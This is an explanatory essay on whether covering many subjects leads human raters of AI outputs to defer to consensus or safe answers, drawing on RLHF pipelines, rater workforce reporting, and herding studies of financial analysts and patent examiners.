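# Breadth of coverage, deference and label quality in human feedback for AI

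## What human feedback is, and what breadth and deference mean

In AI development, human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons and corrections that people give to a model's outputs so that developers can train or evaluate the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, first learn to predict text from enormous collections of human writing. The resulting model is fluent, but it reproduces what was in those collections, including harmful and false material. Developers deal with this partly by hiring people to judge the model's answers and then training the model towards the answers those people prefer. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the answers are called raters, annotators, labellers or tutors.

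Many raters judge medicine, law, code and ethics in the same week. It is an open question whether covering so many subjects makes them fall back on safe answers, the ones most other raters would give, more often than specialists do. The question matters because those answers can end up in training data.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The basic unit of human feedback is the preference label, a record of which of two responses a rater judged better. Some labels also record the strength of the preference or allow a tie. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) reproduces in full a September 2025 Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, in which a worker on Google's AI products describes the job. The worker sees a real or synthetic user prompt and two sample responses. She chooses the response that better fits the written guidelines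 and rates it for any violations. She also judges whether it is true (factuality) and whether it cites accurate sources (groundedness).

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the pipeline from the rater's choice onward. With the collection of prompts in front, it runs like this:

1. The developer collects prompts and has a model write two or more responses to each.
2. Raters compare the responses by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
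3. Where several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, often by taking the majority label, the one that most of them chose.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the combined labels. This second model gives any response a score, which is a prediction of how well people would like it.
5. The developer adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but the model still picks up the raters' habits.

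*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives typical figures of 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, four to eight responses per prompt, three raters per pair, $2 to $5 per comparison, and a final total of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. The labels would then cost roughly $200,000 to $2.5 million, which is probably part of why companies like raters who can label any item.

Under the handbook, developers also discard pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so taken literally the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. Three raters who guess at random are unanimous a quarter of the time, so the filter removes most of the pairs they label, but if all three always choose the longer answer, it removes none. The filter therefore works well against random error but not against errors the raters share, which are the kind deference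 tends to produce.

### Breadth, expertise, workload and time per item

Breadth of coverage is the number of subjects one evaluator has to judge. Expertise is how much that evaluator knows about the subject of a given item. A physicist who gets questions on physics, contract law and nursing has broad coverage but is an expert in only one of the three. A generalist gets items from many subjects without special knowledge of most of them, while a specialist gets items mainly from a subject he or she has trained in.

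Workload is the number of items a rater has to finish in a day or a week, and time per item is how long the rater is allowed for each. A rater can have a light workload and still be rushed on individual items. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear. Yet more than half of those with a set time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, though that could come from covering too many subjects or from bad training. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and a union helped run the survey.

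All four vary inside a single company. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined Google's contractor GlobalLogic in 2024, told Bansal that her topics included health, finance, housing and child development. One day, she said, she had to enter details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Another rater there had her time limit cut from 30 minutes a task to 15 for reading, checking and rating responses of about 500 words each. If either woman's labels got worse, it would be hard for an outsider to tell which change caused it.

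Studies have the same problem, mostly for reasons of convenience. A researcher who wants to know whether expertise matters recruits doctors, gives them medical items, and compares them with crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for small fees. The doctors know more, but they also see only one subject, earn more and may well take longer. Adding subjects to a rater's queue also directly lowers that rater's average expertise, because nobody has training in everything.

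A clean test of breadth would hold expertise, pay and time limits fixed. For example, two matched groups of cardiologists could label the same heart-failure questions, one during a week of only cardiology and the other during a week that also included tax law and Python. If the second group's labels favoured the safe answer more often, breadth would be the likely cause. Most of the available studies instead compare experts with non-experts, so they provide only indirect evidence about breadth.

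### Label quality, and why agreement is a poor stand-in

Label quality is how well a label matches what a careful, well-informed judge would say. For most items no such judge has ever looked, so developers measure something easier, inter-annotator agreement: how often raters give the same label to the same item. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys the measures. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two raters match, and it flatters them whenever one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

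$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters check responses for harm and each marks 90% of them safe. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If they actually match on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. Related measures suit other designs. Krippendorff's alpha, for example, can be calculated even when raters skip some items.

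Kappa therefore detects when two people say "safe" to nearly everything, but not when they follow the same irrelevant cue from item to item. If both always choose the longer response, kappa is 1 even though the labels only record which response was longer. For this reason, James treats agreement as a context-dependent indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different language models labelled alike. On texts where the models disagreed, agreement among the experts fell to 60%, and agreement among the study's own human coders fell in much the same way. Some items are ambiguous even to people who know the subject. If a team of generalists agreed on nearly all of those items, something other than the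 text would probably be producing their agreement.

### What a rater can defer to

Deference means giving weight to someone else's expected or stated judgement in place of one's own reading of the item. Whether it is a fault depends partly on the rater's job, and Coyne distinguishes three. A rater may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case her task is to guess what they would say. She may be supplying evidence about a fact, in which case copying others adds no new evidence. Or she may have some authority as part of a representative sample of the public, in which case voting as she expects others to vote hides the disagreement the sample was meant to capture. The wording of the question also matters. A rater who is asked whether most people would find a response offensive answers honestly by predicting the majority's view.

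Deference also differs from guessing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research on "non-attitudes", answers that people give without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. It proposes detecting them by checking whether a rater's answers stay consistent when an item is repeated later or reworded, or when the order is changed. Removing the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who defers can pass every one of these tests, for example by always picking the more cautious response. Detecting deference therefore requires other signs, which depend on what the rater defers to.

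Raters may defer to the majority answer they expect, or to the answer key. Companies check raters against one another, in some cases through consensus meetings, or against "gold" labels that the designers wrote in advance. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy. Raters who are checked this way have a reason to consider what answer the checker expects. One sign of this deference is matching the majority on items where specialists have established that the majority is wrong. But when there are only two options, every rater who errs matches the wrong majority, deferential or not. The rate of matches therefore needs a baseline, such as the same rater's error rate on similar items that nobody scores.

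Raters can also defer to written guidelines. According to Bansal's article on casilli.fr, GlobalLogic sent raters new rules in April 2025 saying that a model did not commit a safety violation if it repeated a user's hate speech or harassment, as long as it had not generated the material itself. A rater who follows these rules changes her labels that day, regardless of her own view of slurs. This sudden change in labels for the same kind of response is an observable sign of deference. Another would be a gap between a rater's official label and the opinion she gives when asked privately.

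Raters can also defer to the AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave crowdworkers a deliberately ambiguous labelling task along with a language model's suggestions, and observed anchoring, a pull towards the suggested answer. It left the question of whether domain experts would resist this pull to later work. Raters may also defer without a suggestion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data. To measure deference to suggestions, a researcher can show the same item with and without the suggestion and count the labels that move towards it, especially when the suggestion is wrong. To measure deference to confidence, a researcher can plant the same error in a confident response and a hedged one, and compare how often raters catch it.

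Raters can also fall back on a safe default, the answer least likely to be faulted, such as a tie, a middle score or the more cautious response. This default doesn't have to come from any particular person or document. A natural way to look for it is to compare a rater's tie rate in each subject with that of specialists on the same pairs, because some pairs really are ties. It also helps to know whether raters could say they didn't know, since otherwise they had to give some answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically once "I don't know" becomes an option. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, marked some examples "unfamiliar" because the data was so diverse.

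### Who rates what

In December 2024 Google largely stopped letting the contractors who rate Gemini skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. The old guidelines had told them to skip such prompts, in coding or maths for example. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which follows a TechCrunch report on the internal documents, quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Raters could still skip harmful material that requires a special consent form and prompts with essential content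 missing. One contractor objected, having thought the point of skipping was to pass the item to someone better.

Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand.

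That is a fair answer for formatting. It is less convincing for a choice between two medical responses, where the rater has to prefer one and correctness matters most. It is also hard to reconcile with the account of a rater who told Bansal the following year that he had received a query on astrophysics and one on maths, had "no knowledge" of either, and was told to check their accuracy. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, as it says, a deferential rating misleads the company about its model but does not change the model. Where a developer does train on such labels, the rater's note will probably be lost, because the standard training record holds only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no field for doubt.

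The rater with the astrophysics query was not an ordinary generalist. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, divides its Google workforce into generalist raters and "super raters", some of whom work in smaller pods of people with highly specialised knowledge. It began with 25 super raters in 2023, and many of the early hires were teachers. By 2025 the two groups together numbered about 1,800, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, though workers put the figure nearer 1,500 after layoffs. The letter says generalists earn an average of $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85.

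Fraizer reports that super raters do the same kind of work as generalists and earn more because they usually hold a master's or doctoral degree. Although the title suggests specialists, for many of them it reflects education and pay, and is a poor guide to how many subjects they cover. Comparing the two groups' ratings would therefore not test breadth.

In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, the largest team in the company, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. xAI told them it was shrinking its group of generalist tutors, and it announced a tenfold expansion of specialist tutors. The generalists had worked on tasks ranging from coding and finance to video and writing, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. Business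 Insider reported that xAI moved the remaining tutors into specialties, including memes, safety, finance and science, and that advertised pay rose from $35–65 an hour to $45–100. Because subject range, expertise and pay all changed within days of each other, it would be hard to attribute any improvement in Grok to narrower coverage, even with xAI's internal data.

xAI kept hiring specialists into 2026, including the Wall Street traders and credit analysts described in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It paused this hiring in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that applicants had overwhelmed the human resources department and that insiders did not expect the pause to be permanent,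 which suggests it was not a judgment on the value of specialists. Days later, the team got a new head and still had hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). xAI's August job advert, *Human Data Manager* (2026), still refers to tutoring teams and requires the ability to improve annotation with AI agents.

Elsewhere, demand for credentials has grown. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that supply AI developers with lawyers, bankers and programmers at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that professionals earn $100 an hour or more to review AI work, evaluate responses or demonstrate how they approach a problem. That is more than four times what the average super rater earns, so a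 study comparing these experts with GlobalLogic's generalists would be comparing groups that differ in pay as well as knowledge.

People who study or run this work hold four views of how it affects the labels. The first is that breadth itself causes deference, because someone who covers many subjects has firm views on few of them and relies on what others would say for the rest. The second is that pay and checking rules cause the deference, and that a specialist under the same rules would conform just as much. The third is that a single generalist is unreliable but the pooled judgement of several is good enough. The fourth is that AI assistance can replace domain knowledge, so that generalists with the right tools can judge work they could not judge alone.

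## The view that covering many subjects makes evaluators defer

An evaluator who covers sixteen subjects can't study each as closely as someone who covers one. When she disagrees with what most people would say about an item, she has more reason to suspect that she is wrong, so it makes sense for her to move towards the majority. On this view, a developer could hire honest and careful evaluators, pay them well, never check them against one another, and still get labels that lean towards the majority because it gave each evaluator many subjects.

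Few researchers have counted how many subjects each AI rater covers. Most of the evidence comes from financial analysts, who forecast the profits of the companies they follow, and patent examiners, who decide whether inventions deserve a patent. Both professions leave large public records of who judged what.

### How far a rater should lean on other people

A small model makes the argument more exact. Suppose a rater scores a response from 0 to 10 and has a good idea of the consensus, meaning the average score that other raters would give. Her best estimate is then

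$$\text{report} = \text{consensus} + w \times (\text{own reading} - \text{consensus})$$

$$w = \frac{\text{precision of own reading}}{\text{precision of own reading} + \text{precision of consensus}}$$

Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a precise reading is usually close to the truth. If her errors are independent of the consensus's errors, this weight gives the smallest expected squared error. *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) uses the same formula for financial analysts.

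Suppose the consensus has a precision of 1 and the rater's study gives her a fixed total precision of 8, split evenly over *k* subjects. Her precision in each subject is 8/*k*, so *w* is 8/(8 + *k*). The table shows what happens if she reads a response as a 5 and the consensus is 7. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Subjects covered | Weight on own reading (*w*) | Score she reports | Expected squared error, own reading only | Expected squared error, weighted report |
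|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 5.2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 5.7 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The consensus alone has an expected squared error of 1. The rater with sixteen subjects would do worse than that if she trusted only her own judgment, but she does better if she mostly defers, so her deference isn't a sign of laziness or timidity. It is still a problem for the developer, which pays her for what she can add to the consensus. Two-thirds of the weight in her report is on the consensus itself, which the developer can get from its other raters.

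Most preference labels make this worse by forcing an either-or choice. Suppose the consensus favours response A and her own reading favours response B. Under the same formula, she picks B only if her evidence for B is more than *k*/8 times as strong as the consensus evidence for A. This threshold rises from an eighth as strong with one subject to twice as strong with sixteen. If her evidence falls short, she records A, which hides the doubt that a score of 6.3 would have partly shown.

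In this model, covering more subjects makes raters defer more only because they know less about each one. Two equally knowledgeable cardiologists would defer equally on heart-failure questions, even if one of them also rated tax law that week, because rating tax law doesn't reduce her knowledge of cardiology. The model therefore suits raters who learn their subjects on the job or look things up as they go. It suits raters who arrive with a doctorate much less well, at least for items in their own field. It also assumes that studying one subject doesn't help with another and, probably least plausibly, that the rater knows how unreliable her own reading is.

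### Fear of being wrong alone

Some raters defer more than the formula justifies. A rater with four subjects should put a weight of 0.67 on her own reading. If she uses 0.4 because she fears standing out, her report moves from 5.7 to 6.2 and becomes less accurate.

Economists have a theory of why people defer to others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who invest one after another and care about their reputations. Employers can't observe a manager's ability, so they infer it from his choices. If able managers tend to receive the same information while poor ones receive noise, a manager who copies his predecessor looks able, and if both investments fail, the failure looks like bad luck. It can therefore be rational for him to ignore substantial information of his own, even though this is wasteful for everyone else. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000),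 in a comment with the same title, showed that herding doesn't require able managers to receive the same information, except in degenerate cases. This matters for raters because it is far from clear that good raters all notice the same things.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, looked for these incentives in analysts' careers and found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, ones far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts in turn stayed closer to the consensus and were less likely to issue timely forecasts.

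This is good evidence that employers can make it in people's interest to conform. It is weaker evidence about breadth, because the analysts differed in experience and not in how many subjects they covered. A defender of the breadth view could reply that anyone who covers sixteen subjects is a beginner in most of them. That's reasonable, but a rater has a beginner's fears only if her employer punishes mistakes that other raters didn't make, and in that case the employer's rules are at least half of the explanation. The next section covers those rules.

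The safest answer can also differ from the consensus. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were optimistic relative to the consensus made better career moves. An analyst who wants to be safe should therefore forecast above the consensus. In AI feedback, the equivalent might be the more cautious response, which a rater could choose even when she expects most people to prefer the other one.

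### Analysts who follow several industries

Financial analysts are unusually well suited to studying this question because databases list the companies each analyst follows, the consensus forecast is public, and companies eventually announce their actual earnings. A researcher can therefore count the companies an analyst covers, measure how far the analyst's forecasts differ from the consensus, and check how accurate they were.

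Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts as herding if they fell between the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, and as bold if they were above both or below both. For example, if an analyst had forecast $2.00 a share and the consensus is $2.20, a new forecast of $2.10 is herding, while $1.90 or $2.30 is bold. Analysts who followed more industries were less likely to issue bold forecasts. Boldness increased with experience, past accuracy and the size of the analyst's brokerage. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding ones, which suggests that they contained more of what the analyst privately knew.

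This is the most direct support the view has, because Clement and Tse counted subjects per person instead of comparing experts with amateurs. But their result can't separate sensible deference from the fearful kind. Chen and Jiang show why. If *a* is the weight an analyst actually uses and *w* is the efficient one, then

$$\text{mean squared distance from consensus} = \frac{w}{\text{precision of consensus}} \times \left(\frac{a}{w}\right)^2$$

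When everyone weighs efficiently, the last term is 1, and the distances in the illustration above would be 0.89, 0.67 and 0.33 for one, four and sixteen subjects. Analysts who cover many industries would therefore appear to herd even if they had no fear. The measure can even rank people in the wrong order. A generalist whose efficient weight is 0.33, but who overrates himself and uses 0.40, has a mean squared distance of 0.48. A specialist who should use 0.89 but timidly uses 0.80 has a mean squared distance of 0.72, so the overconfident generalist appears to conform more than the timid specialist.

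Analysts who know something useful have a reason to depart from the consensus, so bold forecasts would be more accurate even if every analyst weighed the evidence perfectly. The greater accuracy of bold forecasts therefore doesn't show that a herding analyst would improve by being bolder.

Brokerages also don't assign industries to analysts at random. They might give weaker analysts a mix of unrelated industries that nobody else covers, or a small brokerage might need each analyst to cover more. He, Sun and Li (2023) tried to deal with this in *Does analysts' industrial concentration affect the quality of their forecasts?*, using data on American companies from 1995 to 2017, with 21,396 analyst-years for accuracy and similar numbers for their other tests. Analysts who concentrated on fewer of their industries made more accurate and more timely forecasts, and share prices reacted more strongly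 to those forecasts. The results held up in an instrumental-variable analysis and in checks of how strong a hidden factor would need to be to overturn them. But each analyst's coverage hardly changed over time, so the study could not usefully compare analysts with themselves, and the comparison is still largely between different people.

Their measure adds up the squares of each industry's share of an analyst's work, rather than counting subjects. An analyst with ten companies in each of two industries scores 0.50. One with sixteen companies in one industry and a single company in each of four others scores 0.65, so she counts as more concentrated despite covering more industries. If the finding carries over to raters, it would favour a main subject with a few extras over an even spread. It isn't direct evidence about deference, because He and colleagues measured the quality of forecasts,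 not their distance from the consensus.

Nguyen (2019), in *The Determinants of Financial Analysts' Performance*, came closer to an experiment by using brokerage mergers to compare changes in specialisation with changes in accuracy. After a merger, the analysts who stay often cover a different mix of companies, for reasons that have less to do with their own forecasting. Superior analysts became more accurate when their coverage narrowed to a few industries, but Nguyen found no evidence of a similar gain for inferior ones. This is consistent with the weighting model if the better analysts get more precision out of each hour of study. But the result suggests that moving a mediocre rater from ten subjects to one may achieve little.

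In a separate analysis, Nguyen found that analysts herded more after changing employers, and attributed this to unfamiliar surroundings. This makes it harder to learn from reorganisations such as xAI's, where tutors moved into specialties within days. Newly specialised raters could defer more for a while because their surroundings are unfamiliar, even if narrow coverage eventually makes them defer less.

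The most surprising result for the view that breadth makes evaluators defer comes from Lin's *Analyst Distraction and Herding in Stock Recommendations*. Lin counted an analyst as distracted from a company when she also covered companies in a different industry that had the highest or lowest returns that month, so only analysts who covered at least two industries could be distracted. In 242,427 observations from 1994 to 2021, distracted analysts herded less in their stock recommendations, and the effect was more likely to appear among analysts who covered more companies. Lin attributes this to busy analysts spending less time hearing what colleagues think about the neglected company.

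Lin inferred herding from how share prices responded to recommendations, which is less direct than comparing forecasts. Distraction also lasts about a month, while someone can cover the same range of industries for years, so the result doesn't contradict Clement and Tse. But it does reveal a gap in the weighting model, which ignores the attention it takes to learn the consensus, and an evaluator who is short of attention may not find out what other people think.

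Some people may also defer simply because they are conformists. Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, used machine learning to sort forecast revisions into five types by the weight each one gave to public information. The "herder" type leaned heavily on other analysts' forecasts. Among analysts who covered three companies in a quarter, only 6.7% issued all three forecasts in the same type. The figure would be 4% if the five types were equally common and analysts drew them at random, so the analysts showed little sign of a fixed personal style. This fits the weighting model, in which the same person leans on others for one item and not for the next. It also means a company probably can't get rid of deference by screening out deferential people.

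### Whether analysts defer too much

To find excess deference, a researcher has to compare the weight analysts give their own information with the weight they should give it. Chen and Jiang found a way to do this without seeing that information. If an analyst weighs the evidence efficiently, her forecast's distance from the consensus shouldn't predict her error. If she overrates her own information, she will tend to overshoot, forecasting too high when she goes above the consensus and too low when she goes below it. If she defers too much, she will tend not to move far enough from the consensus. The slope from regressing the error on the distance is 1 − *w*/*a*, where *a* is the weight she gives her own information and *w* is the efficient weight. It is zero for an efficient analyst and negative for one who defers too much.

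They applied this test to 1,367,599 forecasts that 5,306 analysts made between 1985 and 2001. The average slope was 0.19, which means that analysts on average gave their private information about 1.23 times the efficient weight. Fear of being the only one who is wrong should instead lead them to give it too little weight.

When Chen and Jiang counted forecasts instead of averaging the size of their errors, they found that 50.6% overshot. They call the difference from the 50% expected of efficient analysts economically negligible. But 67.4% of forecasts overshot when analysts were more favourable than the consensus, and only 41.2% when they were less favourable, so analysts with bad news tended to hold some of it back.

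Chen and Jiang mostly blame incentives. Analysts leaned further towards good news when their employer had underwriting business with the company. They leaned less towards it early in their careers, when mistakes damage their reputations more. This fits Hong and Kubik's finding that optimism helps analysts' careers. Analysts do hold back, but apparently more to please the companies they cover than to avoid standing out from their peers.

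They also found that among analysts with similar track records, the less able ones exaggerated their private information more. When the news was favourable, an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability overweighted it 79% more than one at the 75th percentile. This fits poorly with the breadth view. On that view, people who knew less should have relied more on others, but these analysts gambled on standing out. Analysts can gain from a lucky gamble, however, because a striking forecast attracts clients and trading commissions. Raters probably don't gain recognition for an unusual preference label, so I would not expect them to gamble in this way, though they might be overconfident.

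*Do financial analysts herd* uses a different test and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, forecasts bunch together as the number of forecasters grows if and only if each forecaster gains by matching the others. The paper found that pattern in a plausible natural experiment, which is evidence of strategic herding. There is therefore decent evidence that analysts defer to others in the sensible way, but whether they defer too much or too little, and by how much, remains in dispute.

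### Fatigue over a working day

A queue that covers many subjects is often also long, and length has effects separate from those of breadth. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) studied 386,924 earnings forecasts from 2002 to 2015 to see how they changed as an analyst issued more in a day. Between the first and second forecast of the day, the share that herded rose by 2.3 percentage points, from about 28% to 30%. The share that simply repeated the analyst's previous number rose by 6.4 points. Accuracy relative to other analysts fell by 18.5%.

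Part of the loss of accuracy reflects differences between analysts and between days. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that a one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of earlier forecasts went with a loss of 0.225 standard deviations of accuracy across all analysts. When they compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, the loss shrank to 0.067. Tired analysts also seem to have repeated themselves much more readily than they copied others. In the stricter comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in earlier forecasts raised the probability of reissuing an old forecast by 8.2%, but the probability of herding by only 0.7%. Among forecasts between $1 and $10, it also made rounding to a multiple of five cents 0.7% more likely.

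About two-thirds of the forecasts were the analyst's only one that day, so they contribute nothing to the same-day comparison. Analysts also chose the order of their work and may have started with the companies they knew best. Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't entirely rule this out, but the results still held when they removed forecasts that followed an earnings announcement and controlled for the time of day.

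The psychology behind the result is contested too. A large experiment across many laboratories found no discernible sign of "ego depletion", the idea that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. Hirshleifer (2020), in *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors*, says the existence of decision fatigue is controversial. The pattern among analysts could be real even if that explanation is wrong.

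The study shows how skilled professionals cut corners by moving towards the consensus, repeating an old answer or choosing a round number. Its findings are not evidence about breadth itself, because an analyst who issues five forecasts for five oil companies has a heavy workload but only one subject.

### Patent examiners and the easy answer

For patent examiners, granting is the safe default. American law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Rejecting an application takes work, because the examiner usually has to search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for something that shows the invention is old or obvious.

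Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, studied 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners. For each application, they calculated what share of the examiner's other applications that year came from the same narrow technology class. Examiners who were one standard deviation more specialised had a grant rate about 3 percentage points lower. They also made applicants narrow their claims slightly more. Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists find the relevant prior art more easily. If so, generalists grant more patents because they miss objections and the default is to grant, rather than because they defer to anyone. A rater who picks the better-written answer after missing a drug interaction makes the same kind of error.

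The same data also include evidence against this view. When Righi and Simcoe compared applications handled by the same examiner, those from the examiner's usual class and those from an unfamiliar one had almost the same chance of success. If unfamiliarity itself pushed people towards the default, those chances should have differed. The 3-point gap may instead reflect who becomes a specialist, or which technologies have specialists. Both are possible because Righi and Simcoe found strong evidence that offices don't distribute applications at random. However, examiners work in teams that each handle one technology, so even an unfamiliar class is a neighbouring one, a much smaller jump than from nursing to contract law.

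Time had a larger and better-established effect. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced the hours they had for each application. For example, the allowance for artificial intelligence applications falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. Using 1.4 million applications and controlling for years of experience, they estimated that cutting the time roughly in half raised grant rates by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are especially slow to write. The resulting patents were also renewed less often and cited less by later patents, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

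The two estimates aren't on the same scale, since one is for a standard deviation change in specialisation and the other is for a halving of time. Some of the senior promotions also reduced supervision. Even so, the time study follows the same people under different conditions, unlike most of the evidence on breadth. If a developer could change only one thing, the patent evidence would favour longer time limits over narrower queues.

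Covering many subjects can also leave evaluators less time to judge each answer if the time limit is the same for every subject. A nurse with fifteen minutes per item may spend all of them checking an answer about nursing, but on a question about contract law she may spend ten of them learning what the terms mean. She would then give more safe ratings even if her character and incentives stayed the same. A longer limit on unfamiliar items might fix much of this.

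### What changes when the evaluator is an AI rater

Analysts can look up the consensus before they publish, but raters seldom see one. They have to guess what other people will choose, and a poor guess should get less weight. In the illustration, suppose that guessing doubles the error variance of the consensus, so its precision falls from 1 to 0.5. A rater who covers sixteen subjects then puts a weight of 0.50 on her own reading, up from 0.33. She still defers more than a specialist, whose weight would be 0.94, but less than she would if she could see the other raters' scores.

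On this view, deference should be strongest where the subject is hard and the popular answer is easy to guess. For example, a rater with no medical training can tell that most people will like a long, confident and polite answer about chemotherapy. If she compares two equally polished proofs, she can't tell which one most people will prefer and may just pick one. Filtering out labels that raters disagree on would catch many of the random errors on the proofs but miss the shared errors on the chemotherapy answer.

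Raters also rarely find out when they have picked the wrong answer, on tax law for example. An analyst sees each quarter how far off her forecasts were, so she can learn how much to trust herself. Without that feedback, raters who cover many subjects could make confident, independent mistakes instead of deferring. The weighting model rules this out only by assuming that people know the limits of their knowledge.

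A developer could check which of these happens with Chen and Jiang's test. The developer would collect numerical scores from raters with different numbers of subjects in their queues, get careful specialist scores for the same items, and regress each rater's error on her distance from the other raters' average. A negative slope that steepened with the number of subjects would suggest that breadth causes excess deference, if time limits, pay and knowledge of the items were the same. A positive slope would be harder to interpret, because a rater who guesses the consensus badly will look bolder than she is.

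## The view that pay and checking rules make raters conform

On this view, raters conform mainly because companies check their ratings against other people's. If a rater earns more or keeps her job by matching other people's answers, she has a reason to give the answer she expects them to give, whether she covers one subject or sixteen. So a company that gave her fewer subjects but kept the checks would get much the same labels.

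### Why a confident rater may answer against her own judgement

Suppose a rater compares two responses about a heart drug. She is 70% sure that response B is better, but she expects 60% of the other raters to choose A because it reads better. The company pays her a $1 bonus if her choice matches that of another, randomly chosen rater. She can expect 60 cents for answering A and 40 cents for answering B. If the bonus depended on being right, she could expect 30 cents for A and 70 cents for B. Under flat pay, she would earn the same either way and could report what she thinks.

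The first sum does not depend on her confidence. She could look up the drug and become 99% sure of B, and A would still earn her 60 cents as long as her forecast of the other raters' answers stayed the same. The bonus therefore gives her a reason to look something up only if it helps her predict what the other raters will say.

Specialists lose the most under this rule. If a cardiologist spots a drug interaction that only one rater in five would notice, reporting it cuts her expected bonus from 80 cents to 20. The developer also needs her most on items like this. But most cardiologists would notice the same interaction, so she would earn more by reporting it if the company compared her only with them. A specialist team could therefore conform less than a mixed one, even if nobody on it knew any more than before.

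Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analysed what two people report when they answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are. They showed that these payments draw out common knowledge, meaning what both people know, both know that the other knows, and so on. If one person recognises dachshunds and the other can only tell dogs from other animals, their common knowledge stops at "dog". Whatever the question, there is a stable outcome in which both people give the best answer that their common knowledge allows. For example, someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the other person might not know the species.

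A rater who labels a woodcock "bird" is still correct, but a rater who has to choose between two responses can't give a vaguer answer that is also true. If the only difference raters can count on one another to notice is that response A is longer and more polite, the answer based on common knowledge is A, even if A recommends a dangerous dose.

### Generic labels in the ESP game

The best-known case of rewarding people for agreement is the ESP game, an online game that collected labels for images. It showed two strangers the same image, and each typed words until they had one in common, which became a label. The players couldn't communicate, and they had two and a half minutes for a set of 15 images. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had produced more than 50 million labels by July 2008.

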